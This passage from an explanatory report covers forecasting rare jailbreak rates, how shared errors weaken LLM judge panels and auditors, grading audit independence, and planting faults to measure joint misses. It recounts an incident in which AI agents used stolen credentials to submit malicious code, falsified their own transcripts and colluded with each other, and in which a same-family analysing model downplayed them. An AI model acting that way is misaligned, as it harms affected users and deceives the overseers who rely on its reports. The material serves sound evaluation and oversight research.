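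All of this assumes that test queries and real queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution or attackers who adapt to the model, and their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. In real use, people share queries that work, so one that would appear once among a million independent draws might be sent thousands of times.

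### What later tests of the forecasts found

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues that even with independent draws, the forecast is accurate only if the scores continue along the straight line and the test set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. The paper demonstrates this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the queries. A random test set of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the line describes only the milder queries and the forecast is too low. A random set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

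Schwarzer and Niekum found the same error with real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

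Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain errors in both directions. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to raise the forecast, even when the true relationship is straight, while leaving out some kinds of query lowers it. These errors can partly cancel, so good accuracy on one collection of queries is weak evidence that the method will work on another. When Schwarzer and Niekum also broke the assumption of a shared distribution, by testing only the mildest kind of attack and forecasting the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

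The researchers propose training the model until its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, which barely changes the model, reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the training requires scores for large sets of queries, and the researchers warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

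Other researchers have worked on estimating the elicitation probabilities themselves. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the alteration makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, but they need access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need this access. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

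Precise estimates for single queries don't show which queries users will send. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. Ten users who ask for the same thing in their own words are therefore not making ten attempts with the same probability of success.

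To test forecasts on unseen queries, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but almost every request had some of its 25 rewordings in the test set, so the experiment shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests. To find out whether it also works for new requests, the researchers would have to keep all rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

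### Making two rates comparable

The most useful thing a red team can publish is the number of attempts and successes for each request. If a request has c successes in n independent attempts, a reader can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts, k, by imagining a random choice of k from the n:

probability of at least one success = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If c of a red team's n attempts on a request succeed, the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts includes at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 50 attempts, this chance is 20% for k = 10. Averaging it over all requests gives the attack success rate for k attempts without assuming that the requests are equally difficult. This method can't give the rate for more attempts than the team made.

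Reporting the rate at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100, shows whether repetition matters. If one system has a lower rate than another at k = 1 but a higher rate at k = 100, which is safer depends on how persistent the attackers are. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing a new attack method with plain repetition of the unmodified requests, using the same number of attempts.

The judge needs testing on both systems. People can label a random sample of answers from each system, preferably without knowing which system wrote them, and use the labels to estimate t and f. Solving the earlier equation then gives a corrected rate for single attempts:

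true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

In the example of the two equally safe systems, this correction gives 50% for both. But its accuracy depends on the labels. If people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each system, errors in estimating t and f alone give the corrected difference between the systems a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the team would struggle to detect a true difference of ten points.

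Both systems should also receive the same requests, because some requests are harder to refuse than others and a shared set removes much of that variation. Suppose each system's success rates on individual requests have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the two systems' rates have a correlation of 0.7. With 300 requests per system, the difference between the average rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the systems receive separate random sets and 1.3 if they share one. The shared set must be equally new to both systems, because a system that was trained on the requests could look safer than it is.

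## Auditors and judges that share the model's errors

Evaluators who use language models as judges often ask several and take the majority verdict, expecting each model to catch the others' mistakes. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

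The condition of separate errors concerns a checker and the system it examines, while Kohli measured errors that checkers share with one another. But that system is usually another language model, so if models from different companies tend to fail on the same items, a judge from one company may well overlook failures in another company's system.

### How nine judges become two votes

Kohli gave the nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. Kohli scored each judge's answers as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, then calculated the correlation between the scores for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation, r, was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives 9 / (1 +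 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. On three other datasets, the number of effective votes ranged from 1.99 to 2.48.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, worked backwards from the rounded figure of two effective votes. With nine judges, 1 + 8r must equal 4.5, so the correlation r is about 0.44. That is higher than the correlation on Kohli's main dataset but matches the 0.440 on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers.

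Adding judges hardly helps, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.391, the limit is about 2.6 votes, and five judges already provide 1.96. Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

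Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because when people disagree about a pair of sentences, the majority answer may just be the more popular reading. But the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

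Choosing judges from different companies made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, found a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges still had only about 2.6 effective votes, though the panel outperformed each of its members.

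Ten downloadable judges did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), with 3.51 effective votes. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors, but no panel in these three studies came close to independence.

### Separately written programs

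Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output so that one team's mistake does no harm. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 programs written separately for a missile-defence problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

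The programmers did not need to copy from one another for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of such failures, which Ghanem adapts to AI, starts from the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let b(x) and t(x) be the probabilities that two programs fail on input x. Even if the programs fail independently on every single input, averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

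The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. It can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that if two teams have to use different methods, and the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, their programs may fail together less often than independent programs would.

According to Ghanem, two teams repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents instead of programmers, and both found substantial coincident failure. One repetition, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), closely followed the original design but reports that groups of three programs that voted on the output were more reliable on average than single programs, so redundancy can be worthwhile even when the calculation used to justify it is wrong.

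### The coincident-failure ratio

The coincident-failure ratio is the rate at which two checkers both miss a fault, divided by the rate expected if their misses were independent. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults. At a ratio of five, both miss 5%, so the second checker catches only half of the faults that the first one misses, instead of 90%.

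Kohli's result implies a ratio of about this size. If two checkers each miss a share p of faults and their misses have correlation r, both miss a fault with probability p² + rp(1 − p), which is 4.94% when p is 10% and r is 0.4375. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same calculation but call it indicative, because Kohli's judges were not auditing anything.

The ratio depends heavily on the miss rate. With the same correlation, it is about 44 if each checker misses 1% of faults and about 2 if each misses 30%. Anyone who reports a ratio should therefore report the miss rates too.

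Two checkers can have a ratio of five even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and each checker misses 70% of the hard faults and one in 30 of the others. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. If their misses are independent within each group, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × (1/30)² = 5% of all faults, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults.

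In this example, a third checker of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate to 3.4%, and further checkers would lower it more. But the same ratio could arise because nearly 5% of faults are invisible to every model of a certain family, in which case adding more models of that family would lower the miss rate by almost nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two statistical models that give the same results for any pair of checkers. With nine checkers, one predicts that 0.94% of faults escape and the other 4.64%. An evaluator has to test at least three checkers on the same faults to find out which prediction is more accurate.

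### A test for shared errors

An auditor wants to distinguish questions that are hard for every model from blind spots that two models share, because using a different checker fixes only the second problem. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues present a test for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, first released in April 2026. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, then compared every pair of models in two stages.

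The first stage looks for joint failures that difficulty doesn't explain:

1. The difficulty of a question is the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong.
2. A regression estimates how likely each model in the pair is to fail at each level of difficulty.
3. If the models fail independently at a given difficulty, the chance that both fail is the product of the two probabilities. With 10% each, that is 1%. A joint failure then counts as an excess of 0.99, and any other outcome as −0.01.
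4. The excesses are averaged with more weight on easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.
5. Simulations of independent failures show how large an average could arise by chance.

The second stage checks whether the two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the test uses other models' errors to estimate how often two models would agree by chance. If those errors are split 60%, 30% and 10% among three wrong options, two unrelated models would give the same wrong answer 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of the time. Only agreement above that rate counts as evidence, and it counts for more when chance agreement was unlikely.

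Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had the strongest link in both stages. Pairs of models from different companies also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with GPT-5. Kuai and colleagues suggest that shared training data or methods may be responsible, but their test does not identify the cause.

They then tested whether judges are too lenient towards models that share their errors. Three of the models judged answers to another 1,000 questions, in law and business. For each model judged, the researchers measured how much less often a judge's "correct" verdicts on that model were right than its "correct" verdicts overall. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.508 with the first measure of shared errors and 0.520 with the second. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

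This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a judge's errors depend on the system it judges, but it has weaknesses. The result for the first measure depends on how much extra weight the test gives easy questions. With none, the correlations fall to 0.289 and 0.032, and the published figures come from the best of the six settings tried. The p-values are also consistent with a sample of only about 34 judge-model pairs, which are not independent because they share judges.

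A model's accuracy could also explain part of the association. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its "correct" verdicts are right about 97% of the time for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 76% of the time for a model with 50% accuracy. Weaker models also make more errors, so there are more chances for the model and judge to fail together. Comparing judged models of similar accuracy would help separate this effect from leniency towards shared errors.

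Kuai and colleagues also tried to use their measures to improve a panel of three judges. Majority voting was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Also giving less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the model they were judging raised it only to 88.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing which judges were accurate. Kohli similarly found that stable methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of simulated independent judges.

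### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed in September 2026 that auditors grade their independence instead of declaring it. Their scheme has three scales, each from 0 to 3. The first covers the principal, meaning whoever controls the auditor. The second covers what they call the substrate, which includes the underlying model, its tools and its safety filters. The third covers the evidence, in particular who could have altered it unnoticed.

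| Grade | Principal | Underlying model and tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model version, prompts and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
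| 3 | An auditor with access rights whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared learned component | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the audited company's model to review the system's own account of events gets a 0 overall, despite a 3 for the principal. An auditor who can't find out which model or tools the other side uses gets at most 1 on the second scale.

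The scales and the rule of taking the lowest grade are proposals. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults various audits would detect, but they use assumed values, not results from actual audits. For example, they assume that when an auditor comes from the same model family as the audited system, 90% of its misses share a cause with the system's. This gives the auditor about a 10% chance of catching a fault the system missed. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, which lowers the figure to 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%.

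The only value based on a measurement is the estimate that about 46% of misses have a common cause when the models come from different vendors. It is derived from the rounded figure of two votes for Kohli's panel. Ghanem says in his paper that nobody has yet directly measured whether models from one family fail together when one writes software, another defends it and a third attacks it.

Even within this model, the overall grade can mislead. An internal team with a quite different model and tamper-proof evidence gets an overall grade of 1, while an outside firm with a 2 on every scale gets a 2. Yet the internal team catches and reports 51.6% of the faults in its worst category, compared with 45.8% for the outside firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades.

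### When the analyst is one of the suspects

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows why the second scale is useful. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits. But they had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many millions of tokens long, and only six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model.

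METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a second copy of Sol review the incident, and its assessment was even less accurate. It suggested that the first copy had overstated the concern, on the grounds that other agents had approved the submission.

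In an early search for deception, Sol also missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search aimed at tampering found at least 96 cases. METR then had Sol look for the writers of 15 messages about the attack in an early set of transcripts. Sol found three, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. These misses may have come more from the instructions or the effort than from shared errors, and METR says better prompts helped somewhat.

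METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied or been deliberately misleading, since the same model had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity. METR noticed no specific lie but was not confident that it would have. This particularly affects the finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, because that finding relies on Sol to report such reasoning whenever it occurred. The evidence that the message board existed depends less on Sol's judgement, because the investigators read many of the messages themselves.

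On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, METR would probably get a 2 for the principal, a 0 or 1 for the underlying model and a 1 for the evidence, which came from OpenAI's logs. But without a model, METR could have read only a tiny part of the record. A model from another company might have been less likely to favor the agents, though Kohli's results suggest that it would have made many of the same ordinary mistakes as Sol.

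### Finding faults and ruling them out

If the aim is to find as many failures as possible, there is good reason to use a related model as the attacker. It may find the target's weaknesses more easily, because an input that deceives one model often deceives others with the same ancestry. It can also test attacks on a copy of itself without alerting anyone.

Shared errors do little to undermine a finding once someone has confirmed it independently. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Those flaws are real even if the systems missed others. The confirmation has to come from outside, such as from a person or from running the attack, because an attacker and a judge with the same misconception could both mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one.

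A claim that no serious fault exists is much more vulnerable to shared errors, because it depends on what the auditor would have noticed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain fault. If an auditor who misses 10% of such faults reports finding nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If shared errors make the auditor miss half of the faults this system tends to have, an identical report lowers it only to about 33%.

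### Planting faults

Evaluators can measure shared errors by planting known faults and counting how many both the system and its checker miss. For a chatbot, they could write 100 disguised harmful requests and see which ones it complies with. Separately, they would show the judge a human-written harmful answer to every request, including those the chatbot refuses, and see which answers it passes as harmless. Without the answers to refused requests, they would know the judge's error rate only where the chatbot fails, and couldn't compare it with the rate where the chatbot succeeds.

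If the chatbot and the judge each fail on 10 of the 100 requests and their errors are unrelated, they should both fail on about one. If they both fail on the same five, the ratio of actual to expected joint failures is five. Unrelated errors would produce five or more joint failures only about once in 1,500 such tests. The evaluators should also compare requests of similar difficulty, as Kuai and colleagues did with exam questions, to see whether the joint failures occur simply because some requests are hard for any model.

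Ghanem suggests adapting this to software by comparing two miss rates. If a checker misses 10% of planted flaws but 50% of the flaws that a particular model wrote, the ratio is again five. Measuring the second rate requires another way to find the model's flaws, such as user reports, because the checker can't list the ones it missed. The planted flaws must also be about as hard to spot as the model's own, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

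Neither model should help write the planted faults. A model asked to invent faults will tend to produce kinds it already recognises, so the test would leave out the blind spots it is meant to reveal. People have blind spots too, so faults from past incidents are a useful addition.

The number of faults required rises steeply as the checkers improve. If the system and its checker each fail on 1% of items, and they fail together five times as often as they would if their errors were independent, then both fail on 0.05% of items. People would have to plant 20,000 faults to expect ten joint failures.
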